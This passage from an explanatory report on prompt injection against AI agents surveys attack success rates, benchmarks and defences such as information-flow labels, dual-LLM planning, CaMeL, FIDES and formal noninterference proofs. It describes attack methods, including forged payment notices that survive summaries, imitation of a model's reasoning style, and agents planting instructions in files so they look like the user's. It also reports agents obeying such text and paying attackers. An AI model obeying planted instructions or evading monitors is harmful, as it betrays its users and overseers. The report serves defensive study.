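In another test, the user had clearly stated the landlord's account number, and a forged notice gave a different one. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. A list derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 290 of 320 cases (91%), while a list derived from the user's words never did. When a stronger model wrote the list, the rate fell to 59%. An agent acting on such lists paid the attacker in 33 of 80 runs.

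Better summaries help against some attacks. Recent models flagged planted instructions as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept the attacker's details. But they rarely flagged an account number written as plain data, since genuine notices contain account numbers too.

Fei and colleagues prove that this limit applies to any system that judges by text alone. Let *p*ₗ be the probability that the system permits an action based on a genuine record, and *p*ₐ the probability that it permits the action when an attacker wrote the record. Then

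*p*ₗ − *p*ₐ ≤ *d*

where *d* measures how different the texts are in the two cases, from 0 if they are statistically identical to 1 if they never overlap. (Mathematicians call this the total variation distance.) Suppose *d* is 0.1 and a system accepts 95% of genuine notices. It must then accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgeries are perfect, it has to accept them as often as the real thing. To do better, a system needs information from outside the text, such as a reliable record of who sent it.

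The banking results depend on Fei and colleagues' decision to have Progent write a new list for each request. Progent's designers had it write one list per session, which a later summary can't change. Fei and colleagues did otherwise because the agent completed the user's second task in only 7 of 60 sessions with a fixed list, compared with 41 of 60 with new lists. Their results also come from tests, and the live products sometimes did better. In 19 of 20 Claude Code sessions, the summary kept the attacker's account number but described the payment as an instruction the agent had declined, and the new list omitted the account. But when a forged notice gave the account as a plain field, the list allowed the redirected rent in four of five sessions.

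Codex has a reviewer that checks risky tool calls against what the user authorised. On 15 October 2026 OpenAI changed the reviewer so that it attributes summaries to the assistant. Fei and colleagues rewrote a saved summary so that it falsely reported a request from the user. The old reviewer approved 5 of 33 resulting calls, and the new one approved none.

One proposed defense keeps the user's messages word for word, separate from the summary, with a cryptographic tag that proves where they came from. Storage that keeps labels on all data applies the same idea more broadly. But if the user asks the agent to pay whatever account a notice gives, an attacker who forged the notice still gets the money, even though the user's words are authentic.

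Relabelling summaries also doesn't cover files that the agent can edit. Claude Code, for example, loads a project's instruction file as a user message at the start of a session. A manipulated agent that can write to that file can leave instructions that will appear to come from the user in the next session. Fei and colleagues built a filter modelled on OpenAI's change and fed it false records through such files. The filter accepted the records as the user's.

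## How often manipulation succeeds and what the rates show

Måløy's worm spreads only if Copilot copies the worm's instructions often enough, and a planted email works only if the assistant obeys it. Researchers and vendors measure this with an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Published rates range from zero to almost 100%, but both the models and the tests differ, so a rate means little without its test conditions.

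### What goes into a rate

A tester first chooses a scenario, which consists of an application with certain tools, a task from its user, and a place for the attacker's text. For the mail assistant, the task could be to summarise today's mail, and the attacker's text could go in the body of one message. The tester also needs a goal for the attacker and a way to check whether it was met. If the goal is to get the payroll file to an outside address, the attack has failed when the assistant repeats the planted instruction in its summary but sends nothing. The same behaviour would count as a success for an attacker who only wanted to influence the summary.

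The scenario can matter more than the model. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases, or 57.1% with Anthropic's extra safeguards on.

Those last figures count a case as lost if any attempt up to that point succeeded. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. Real results climb more slowly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates that the security testing company Gray Swan measured for a model from November 2025, and the last column below shows what independence would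 predict:

| Attempts | Measured | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The gap probably exists because attempts on the same scenario tend to have the same outcome. Manipulation almost always fails in some scenarios and succeeds easily in others, so further attempts where it usually fails add few successes. The average success rate across scenarios therefore describes few of them well.

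The remaining choice, between fixed and adaptive attacks, has misled people more than any other. A fixed attack is text written before the test, often before the defence existed. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence and revises the text after each failure.

### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

Much of the research on defences uses AgentDojo, a public test bed that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It gives an agent everyday jobs, such as rescheduling a meeting or adding someone to a Slack channel, and plants an attacker's instructions in the data the agent reads. Testers record how often the agent does what the attacker wants and how often it finishes the user's job.

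Judging a defence requires both the attack success rate and the task completion rate, because a defence can stop attacks by making the agent useless. PromptGuard, a detector that scans incoming text, discards any document it flags, including any data the agent needed from it. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (2026) reports a test in which a small model protected by PromptGuard resisted most attacks but completed the user's task only 16.19% of the time.

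AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, so Dongol's warning about benchmarks of known attacks applies to it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) gives the same warning about designs that restrict an agent's actions with ordinary code. The published scores for these designs also come mostly from fixed attacks.

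In a study covered by Help Net Security, researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH in Stockholm trained small models to check whether each action served the user's request. With these checks in place, ready-made attacks on AgentDojo succeeded less than 0.5% of the time, but adaptive attackers, who could rewrite their text about 250 times, succeeded on up to 10% of a set of 40 tasks. The second rate was higher partly because the researchers had chosen tasks on which simple attacks worked when the model had no protection, and partly because 250 tries give more chances than one.

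The same researchers found that the number of attacks in a collection is a poor measure of how useful it is. They ran two automated attack tools against one model, which produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks, then retrained a separate copy of the model on each set. In the worst case, new attacks succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on the larger set, compared with 11 for the other. Three of their four experiments showed the same pattern. The researchers think the tools had reworded a few tricks thousands of times. A vendor that claims to have tested against thousands of attacks may likewise have tested against only a few distinct ones.

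### Twelve defences and attackers who adapt

The best-known evidence on adaptive attacks comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The team tried hard to break twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

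For each defence, the researchers used the same kind of test as its designers and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attackers generated a text, then used the system's response to improve the next one. The researchers also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people attacked some of the same defences by hand. They checked the successes manually because the models that usually grade such tests can be fooled too.

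| Defence | How it is meant to work | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Put a separate detector around the model | Over 90% |
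| PIGuard | Also a detector | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the model twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and MetaSecAlign let through 2%. Judged by those scores, each defence would have seemed to nearly solve the problem.

The tests differed, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. PIGuard's 71% may reflect a better detector or just a harder test. The attackers also had advantages that a stranger writing to the mail assistant lacks. For example, the automated attack on the detectors received the detector's confidence score after every try, which showed whether it was getting closer.

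The results of the human competition partly address this objection. Participants had limited information and feedback, yet they found successful attacks in every case that the team evaluated. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases and the participants in all of them. The participants' rate combines the efforts of hundreds of people, so it doesn't mean that any one of them could have succeeded in every case.

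Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken and deliberately didn't study how hard that was, so they allowed the attacker plenty of computing power. Their rates therefore show that these defences provided no guarantee, but not how hard it is to attack someone who uses one. The models have also changed since 2025, partly because their developers now train them against automated attackers of this kind.

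### The rates for current models

Most of the recent figures come from system cards, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the card's results on a Gray Swan benchmark, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports on its browser test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, contains results from Gray Swan and from OpenAI's own automated attacker, GPT-Red.

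Gray Swan has since begun to publish results itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan pays for these evaluations and controls the findings. In the first edition, in December 2026, Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest injection success rates, with Anthropic's models close behind.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success | Source |
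|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser, 129 scenarios | Not stated | On | 0% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan benchmark, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, indirect injection | Average per attempt | Not stated | 0.21% | OpenAI |
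| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-Red, direct injection | Average per attempt | Not stated | 0.01% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | Not stated | 2.3% | iAfrica |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan tracker | 15 | Not stated | 2.5% | iAfrica |

Astra's rate is four times Opus 5's, but the two can't be compared directly because the two cards use different sets of Gray Swan attacks. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, appears in both, and its rate within 15 attempts is 20.0% in Anthropic's card and 27.0% in OpenAI's. The set in OpenAI's card was probably harder to resist, at least for that model. TechFeed adds that Anthropic helped develop the benchmark in its own card, together with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. That doesn't make the result wrong, but it is a reason to value the tracker, where one company tests everyone's models.

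The benchmark in Anthropic's card has 1,130 attacks but only 28 scenarios, so its average can hide a serious weakness in one of them. If every scenario counts equally, a model could have an average attack success rate of 2.0% even if attacks succeeded 56% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27. The average would then be of little use to someone whose application resembles that one scenario.

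An adaptive test can give a much higher attack success rate than a benchmark does for the same model. On the benchmark, 0.5% of single attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that in a coding environment, where Gray Swan's automated attacker adapted to the model, the rate was 7.03% without safeguards and 2.09% with them.

OpenAI's internal results have a different weakness, because OpenAI trained Astra against GPT-Red and then tested it with GPT-Red evaluations. Astra's rate of 0.21% is still a real improvement on Sol's 3.77%. But attacks from outside the company succeeded within 15 attempts in 8.5% of cases, even with safeguards on. OpenAI stopped using two earlier injection tests because recent models nearly always passed them. Models may come to pass the newer tests nearly every time too, which would show progress against those attacks but make the tests less informative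 about others.

Attack success rates differ greatly between the best and worst models. In the tracker, 94.3% of attacks on Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL succeeded within 15 attempts, even though Nvidia had helped Gray Swan develop new tests for the tracker. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company that hosts an open model itself to save money or keep its data in-house can't assume that the rates for Anthropic's or Google's models apply.

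Even the best models fail in some tests. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor claims successful attacks on the leading models of every provider, including Gemini 4 Carbon. Its scenarios are long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them, though this does not invalidate the attacks that work.

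### What zero successes can establish

Two tests in the summer of 2026 produced no successful attacks. In the first, Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code in auto mode. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios that Anthropic hadn't seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, according to Anthropic's announcement, which Willison quotes.

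This doesn't conflict with the approval study of 1,053 testers, in which auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, because the vendor inserted those commands itself. No attacker had to persuade the model to propose them.

In the second test, Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on OpenClaw and Claude Opus 4.6, and try to make it reveal a secret file. Its prompt prohibited disclosing credentials or running commands because of an email. About 2,000 people made around 6,000 attempts. Nobody got the secret, but the emails cost Irarrázaval $500 in model fees and led Google to suspend the account.

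A run of failures puts a limit on how high the true rate can plausibly be. Statisticians usually take the upper bound as the value of *p* at which the chance of *n* independent failures, (1 − *p*)ⁿ, falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

For 720 attempts, the bound is about 0.4%. A higher rate would have produced at least one success in 95% of such tests.

But the 720 attempts weren't 720 different attacks. Trajectory Labs repeated each scenario ten times, and if a scenario either always works or never does, the nine repeats add nothing. There are then only 72 independent results, and the bound rises to about 4%. The truth probably lies in between. A standard correction from survey statistics replaces 720 with 720/(1 + 9*r*), where *r* measures how strongly the repeats agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for always:

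| Agreement between repeats (*r*) | Equivalent independent attempts | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 720 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 131 | 2.3% |
| 1 | 72 | 4.1% |

All 6,000 messages in the email challenge went to one assistant with one prompt and one secret, so the result is weaker evidence than the low figure of 3/6,000, or 0.05%, suggests. It shows a good deal about that assistant but very little about one with different instructions, a different task or a tool it is supposed to use on strangers' behalf. Many participants probably also tried similar ideas.

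Even a rate well under these bounds can be too high. If an attack works once in 1,000 tries, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Trajectory Labs' test couldn't have ruled out a rate of 0.1%, because 720 attempts at that rate would all fail nearly half the time. To bound the rate at one in a million, a tester would need about three million independent attempts with no successes.

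These calculations also assume that future attacks resemble the tested ones. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) contrasts Trajectory Labs' zero with Rehberger's August 2026 result, in which a targeted attack on Claude Code in auto mode succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't classic prompt injection, because the model never obeyed an instruction from the attacker, but that distinction wouldn't help the victim. Trajectory Labs' and Rehberger's results can both be correct, since a bound calculated from 72 scenarios covers only attacks drawn from the same source as those scenarios.

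### Why wording changes the rate so much

Attackers don't choose attacks at random, so an average success rate can understate the risk. An average of 0.1% across a large, varied collection of attacks could mean that every attack works one time in 1,000, or that one attack in every 1,000 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, an attacker who finds an attack that works needs to send it only once.

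Ye and colleagues tested their theory that models use the style of a text to judge its role, such as whether it is user input or their own reasoning. They sent several OpenAI models harmful requests along with a passage that imitated the target model's reasoning. These attacks succeeded 61% of the time on average. When another model rephrased the passage to keep its argument but remove the stylistic traits of the target's reasoning, the average success rate fell to 10%.

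A person would read the two versions as the same argument, so a tester could easily treat them as one attack. The tester would then report that the models usually fail or usually resist, depending on which version they happened to write.

Those requests were jailbreaks that a user typed. In a second experiment, the researchers put the attack in a web page. They asked an agent with a command line and a file of secrets to summarise the page, which contained an order to upload the file. The plain order worked 26% of the time on one model and 0–2% of the time on the others. When the researchers added imitation reasoning to the same order, it worked 56–70% of the time on every model.

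A third experiment varied only the text around the order to upload the file, using 212 templates. When 1,000 attempts were grouped by how strongly the model's internal activations represented the order as coming from the user, 2% succeeded in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. An attacker would care little about the average over all the templates, because they would just use those in the highest group.

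The models in these experiments are older than those in the table of current rates, and developers may since have trained their models to resist this imitation. If Ye and colleagues are right that such defences only detect wording, a new style could raise the rate again. Their results don't show how hard it would be to find one.

An attacker can search for an attack that works without alerting the victim. Khan tested his attack on his own copy of Cline's repository before telling anyone. Someone who wants to attack a popular assistant can likewise open an account, give it an invented mailbox, and revise the planted email until it works. The victim might then receive only one message. A success rate "within 15 attempts" would describe this attacker poorly, because they may have made thousands of attempts on a private copy.

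### Costlier attacks, but no guarantee

The fall in measured rates is real progress, because it appears even when the test stays the same. On Anthropic's benchmark, the rate of success within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. On OpenAI's, it fell from 27.0% for Sol to 8.5% for Astra. In the GPT-Red test of indirect injection, an attacker trying at random would need an average of about 27 attempts for one success against Sol and about 476 against Astra.

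This matters because many attackers aren't patient. Someone who copies a planted instruction from a security blog will now usually fail against a leading model, and failed attempts leave evidence, such as 6,000 strange emails. Willison, who has long warned about prompt injection, writes that the laboratories' training does appear to have made these attacks much harder. Nasr and colleagues recommend detectors as one layer of protection against unsophisticated attackers, although they broke every detector they tested.

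A low success rate can still be dangerous because an attacker can make many attempts. If someone sends the same email to 100,000 assistants and it works on 0.2% of them, it succeeds about 200 times. When Anthropic launched a browser extension with Opus 4.5, its best configuration had reduced an adaptive attacker's success to 1.4% of attempts, but the company wrote that even a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk". Willison concludes from the email challenge that he still wouldn't deploy a system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible damage.

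TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* points out that OpenAI's test percentages aren't the probability of a breach in real use. That probability also depends on how many hostile messages arrive and how effective they are, and few operators know either.

If the mail assistant receives 1,000 hostile emails a year and obeys 0.2% of them, its operator should expect about two successful manipulations a year. That may be tolerable if the assistant can only write summaries, since it probably makes more mistakes than that without being manipulated. But two a year is far too many if it can send the payroll file to a stranger, and switching to a model with half the rate would still leave about one.

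## Designs that keep guarantees when the model is compromised

To offer a guarantee, a design must assume that the model is fully compromised and rely on ordinary code to limit the consequences. Such designs also prevent the assistant from doing some tasks its owner wants, and this loss matters as much as the attacks they stop.

### Fewer privileges after reading a stranger's text

In the simplest design, a model that processes a party's text keeps only that party's privileges, a rule relayed by David C. Once the mail assistant has opened a stranger's email, it may only show the owner some text, which the stranger could already do by writing to them. If it has read text from several people, it keeps only the privileges they all share.

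Applied strictly, this rule forbids some ordinary tasks. The assistant can't summarise today's mail one message at a time, because opening one message removes its permission to open the next. The program would have to fetch all the mail before the model reads any of it, or start a new session for each message.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is more permissive. It allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: processing untrustworthy input, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change things or communicate externally. Willison's trifecta partly inspired the rule, but Meta's version also covers changes that leak nothing, such as deleting files. An agent that needs all three must be supervised, usually through human approval.

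Meta's own example is an assistant that reads, searches and answers a user's email. Its developer could let it read mail only from trusted senders, or take away its access to anything sensitive. Another option is to let it send only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Applied to the mail assistant, the two rules give these results:

| Task | Privileges drop to the sender's | Rule of Two |
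|---|---|---|
| Send a message that the owner dictated | Possible | Possible |
| Summarise today's mail | Possible if the program fetches all the mail first | Possible if the assistant can't send mail or fetch pages |
| Find a flight number and forward it to the owner's partner | Impossible | Possible if the partner is a trusted recipient or a person checks the draft |
| Answer strangers' meeting requests overnight | Impossible | Impossible, since nobody is awake to approve the replies |

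Meta concedes that the rule is hard to apply to background work. Some of its suggestions are also weaker than they look. For example, accepting mail only from friends doesn't help if a friend's assistant passes on planted text, as the Morris II worm made assistants do. Meta writes that the rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risks, which is true where code removes a property, but where human approval replaces a restriction, the result depends on the person approving. Meta itself mentions users who blindly confirm a warning.

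An agent can also change its configuration partway through a session. In Meta's example, the agent browses the web without access to private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The attacker's text is still in the input when the private data arrives, but the agent can no longer send that data out.

### Labels that travel with the data

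Both rules apply to a whole session, whereas information-flow control works on individual pieces of data. Each piece has a secrecy label, which lists who may read it, and a trust label, which records whether an outsider could have written it. Before a tool call runs, a runtime monitor checks the labels against a set of rules. Costa and colleagues worked out how to do this for agents.

When the program combines two pieces of data, the result's labels carry the restrictions of both. If the owner, Priya and Tom may read one file, and Priya, Tom and Lena may read another, only Priya and Tom may read a summary of both. If an outsider could have written either file, the summary is untrusted. Because a model mixes its inputs, all of its output gets their combined labels.

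When the owner asks for the flight number, the conversation starts out trusted. The program searches the mailbox and adds the airline's email, which it labels as untrusted and readable only by the airline and the owner. The conversation now carries those labels, and so does the model's request to email the partner. The monitor allows a request with consequences only if the request is trusted, and it allows information to go only to people on that information's list of readers. This request breaks both rules, so the monitor refuses it. The wording of the airline's email can't affect the decision, because the monitor checks only the labels.

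Costa and colleagues explain that with only the secrecy rule, a stranger could make the assistant send emails, but only to people who may already read their contents. With only the trust rule, they explain, the assistant could send private mail to new people, but only if nothing untrusted had influenced the decision, so the owner presumably intended it. A developer who wants the partner to receive flight numbers could therefore drop the secrecy rule for such messages. The trust rule would still block this message because the model had already processed the airline's email when it generated the send request.

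### Noninterference, and why useful assistants break it

Noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer defined in 1982, is a much stricter standard for confidentiality. It means that what an observer sees doesn't depend on the secrets at all. For an agent, let Obs(*s*, *a*) be everything the attacker sees when the private data is *s* and the attacker has sent *a*. Noninterference requires that

Obs(*s*₁, *a*) = Obs(*s*₂, *a*)

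for every *a* and every pair of possible secrets *s*₁ and *s*₂.

Dongol gives the example of an assistant that answers anyone's meeting request with its owner's free times. An attacker can send a request too, and the reply depends on the owner's calendar, so the assistant breaks noninterference even if its model never follows a stranger's instructions. A developer can write exceptions that allow particular disclosures (called declassification), but each task needs a new set.

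Costa and colleagues also consider noninterference too restrictive. Under it, an agent that had read anything private could effectively never again make a call that changes something outsiders can see. They settle for explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from copying private data into such a call but doesn't stop outsiders from inferring private information from which calls it makes. For example, if the agent books a restaurant only when its user's evening is free, the booking reveals that the evening was free, even though the call contains no data copied from the calendar.

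### Keeping the planner away from the mail

The trust rule blocked the flight number because one model both read the email and chose the next tool call. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) had proposed dividing these tasks between two models. A privileged model plans and requests tool calls but never reads untrusted content, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answers in named variables, and the privileged model uses the names without seeing the values.

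This makes the flight request possible. The privileged model plans three steps using only the owner's words: find the latest email about the trip, have the quarantined model extract the flight number, and send the result to the partner. A planted email can't add a step or change the recipient, because only the quarantined model reads it, and that model has no tools.

The dual-LLM pattern stops untrusted text from choosing tool calls, but the text can still corrupt the values those calls use. Willison later discussed the request "Send Bob the document he requested in our last meeting". The meeting notes determine which document to send and may also supply Bob's address. If an attacker has altered the notes, the application can follow a sound plan and still send a confidential document to the wrong person. Willison proposed the pattern a year before AgentDojo existed, so it had no task-completion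 rate on that benchmark.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) adds labels to the pattern. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the privileged model writes its plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the plan and tags every value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call runs, a policy allows or denies it based on the tool, the arguments and their tags. If the altered notes supply a stranger's address, the policy can deny the call because the stranger isn't among the document's permitted readers.

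CaMeL's designers claim that untrusted text can neither change the plan nor send data where the policies forbid. They argued this from the way the system works and left a formal proof to later research. Findings differ on how much CaMeL reduces task completion. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stops nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks while completing a comparable share of the tasks. But Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, found that turning on the policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completed. Both findings can be right, because many banking tasks require the agent to act on what a document says, which the policies restrict.

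### FIDES and the price of the checks

FIDES, the agent design that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, hides data from the planning model in a variable only if showing it would make the conversation's label stricter. In a list of bank transactions, for example, the model can see the trusted dates and amounts, but FIDES hides the descriptions, which outsiders wrote.

The planning model can also query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer. Suppose the owner wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The planning model needs only a yes or no, which can't carry an instruction, so a policy can let this untrusted bit influence the plan. An attacker could make the assistant create a false event but couldn't make it send mail.

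Costa and colleagues claim that FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy and enforces whatever rules the developer sets for trusted actions. They tested it on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, averaging five runs. The completion rates below are for tests without attacks, and the average gives the four groups of tasks equal weight. The last column counts successful attacks in separate tests, excluding cases they thought AgentDojo had misjudged.

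| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% | 0 |
| FIDES, no checks | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 60.6% | 21 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% | 0 |

With GPT-4o, security lowered the average by about 34 percentage points. Most of the loss came not from refused calls but from working with hidden variables, which lowered the average by 23.7 points because the model confused their names or made unnecessary calls. The checks lowered it by roughly another 11. Costa and colleagues' introduction gives the loss from hidden variables as only 6.3%, which doesn't fit these results and may refer to a stronger model. Better models reduce the loss. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES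 completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16.

A better model can't recover all of the loss, however. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the right tool calls depend on what the agent reads. These tasks make up 5% of the workspace tasks, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Some require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocks most of these by design. Completing them safely would require evidence that the file's author had authority, which the text can't provide.

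### Comparing an agent with one that never obeys

Noninterference rules out even the meeting assistant's intended behavior, whereas Dongol's framework, PlanTERS, rules out only the behavior that an injection adds. PlanTERS covers agents that plan before they execute. A trusted planner fixes the steps from the user's request before the agent reads anything untrusted, and a runtime monitor decides whether to allow each tool call and each read of untrusted content.

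PlanTERS compares each agent with a reference agent, which has the same plan and the same monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content. Say that an agent leaks a pair of secrets if some message from the attacker makes it behave visibly differently for each. Noninterference means that it leaks no pairs. Relative security means that

leaks(agent) ⊆ leaks(reference agent)

so that an attacker can't distinguish any secrets through injection that they couldn't have distinguished through the task itself. The two agents may receive different messages from the attacker, which matters in the meeting example below.

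| Example | What an obeyed email obtains | What the reference agent reveals | Relatively secure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent looks up Alice's account number, then summarises an email for her | The account number, in a web request | Nothing, because the plan makes no web request | No |
| The agent may send Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting | The calendar, without a meeting request | The calendar, in response to a genuine request | Yes |
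| The same agent also has a private reset code in memory | The reset code | Never the reset code, whatever the email | No |

This definition is attractive because the plan determines which disclosures are permitted, so nobody has to list them. But Dongol shows that the definition can be too permissive. Suppose an agent's task is to tell anyone who guesses a PIN whether the guess is right, and an injection makes it send the whole PIN. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because for any two PINs, some guess would have told them apart. Yet guessing a four-digit PIN may take thousands of tries, while the injection reveals it in one. A stricter version, in which the message sent to the reference agent can't depend on the secret, rejects this agent.

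Each of Dongol's results also depends on a threat model with three axes, and a design that is secure under one threat model can leak under another. The first axis is what the attacker observes, which may be the contents and order of the messages that get out, the timing of each step, or even which requests the monitor refuses. The second is how much the attacker controls the model, including which texts the model treats as instructions and when it obeys them. The third is what an obeyed instruction can do. It may make a single tool call, run several steps, or, in the dual-LLM pattern, corrupt an answer.

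### The fence theorem and its conditions

Dongol uses the term "fence" for a monitor that takes tools away once the agent reads untrusted content. His main result, the fence theorem, is that if the fence removes every tool an injection could call, every plan is relatively secure, whichever texts the model follows. This holds because the monitor silently refuses each injected call, so the attacker sees only what the reference agent would have shown them. Such a fence also satisfies the stricter version of relative security.

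The theorem has several conditions, and Dongol's other examples show why it needs them:

| Condition | What can happen otherwise |
|---|---|
| The fence removes every tool an injection could call | A hostile tool supplier's description makes the agent misuse a trusted supplier's mail tool |
| It takes effect by the first read of untrusted content | An injected call sends whatever is already in memory before the fence goes up |
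| The program doesn't return the tools while the text is still in the input | The agent obeys yesterday's email when today's task restores its ability to send |
| Each injection makes only a single call | An obeyed email overwrites a value with a secret, and the plan itself then sends that value |
| The attacker sees only the contents and order of messages | An error message about a refused call reveals one of the user's private settings |

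The theorem also requires that the model follow injected instructions on a schedule fixed in advance. Dongol leaves open the case where whether the model follows them depends on a secret or on the monitor's replies. For an agent that runs indefinitely, the theorem also requires that the model eventually stop following injections.

A fence works for the summariser but prevents the agent from completing the flight request. PlanTERS doesn't count this as a failure, because the reference agent has the same monitor and can't complete the request either.

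Combining two permissions can also cause a leak that neither causes alone. The summariser is secure if it can only read the inbox, or if it can only fetch web pages, but it leaks if it can do both. A developer therefore can't approve tools one at a time and assume the whole set is safe. Isabelle/HOL, a program for verifying proofs, checked all of these results in about 31,600 lines.

### Approving a tool or approving a message

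An approval lets an agent use a tool after reading untrusted content, so the agent can complete tasks that a fence would otherwise block. In Dongol's example, an agent reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply, and sends it. How much the approval protects Alice depends on what the monitor records.

If Alice's approval covers the tool, the monitor permits the next message whatever it contains. An injection that takes effect after she approves her reply but before the agent sends it can make the agent send her private data to the attacker. That message uses up the approval, so her reply never goes out.

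If the user approves the exact message, the monitor permits only that message. An injected attempt to send private data fails unless the data is identical to the approved message. An attacker who sees only messages learns nothing, because one message with the approved text arrives whether or not the data matches. An attacker who can time the agent's steps may learn that the data matches, because the injected copy then goes out one step early.

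That leak is tiny, and exact approval is the better design. But exact approval guarantees only that the agent sends what Alice approved. If a model drafted the reply from a stranger's email and Alice approved it without reading it properly, the monitor will send whatever the stranger wanted.

### A proof about the program that runs the agent

PlanTERS is a mathematical description of agents, and a real program might not match it. In particular, a program can easily track labels incorrectly. Garby and colleagues identify two leaks in CaMeL that show how this can happen.

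One leak depends on a step that doesn't run. For example, a plan might start with two public values, `low` and `rich`, both set to true. If the account balance exceeds a threshold, the plan sets `low` to false. Next, if `low` is still true, it sets `rich` to false. Finally, if `rich` is still true, it emails an outsider.

| | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
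| `low` | False, tagged secret | True, public |
| `rich` | True, public | False, public |
| Email | Sent | Not sent |

The email's arrival reveals that the balance is high, but CaMeL allows the email because `rich` has no secret tag. The interpreter tags a value only when a step changes it, and when the balance is high, the step that would change `rich` never runs. An attacker can't directly insert this plan because it comes from the user's request, so the privileged model would have to write a similar one by accident.

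The other leak is in the ordinary Python code around the interpreter, which retries failed plans without tracking labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each retry can reveal one bit of the secret, and enough retries can reveal all of it.

Garby and colleagues designed LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label and every operation passes the labels on. A program can start a separate conversation with the model or clear the current one, so a developer can build a dual-LLM agent or choose another arrangement. The researchers proved noninterference for every program in the language, including those in which the model writes and runs code. They checked the proof in Lean, another proof-verification system. The proof covers the same interpreter that calls the model, which removes much of the usual gap between a proof and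 the software people run.

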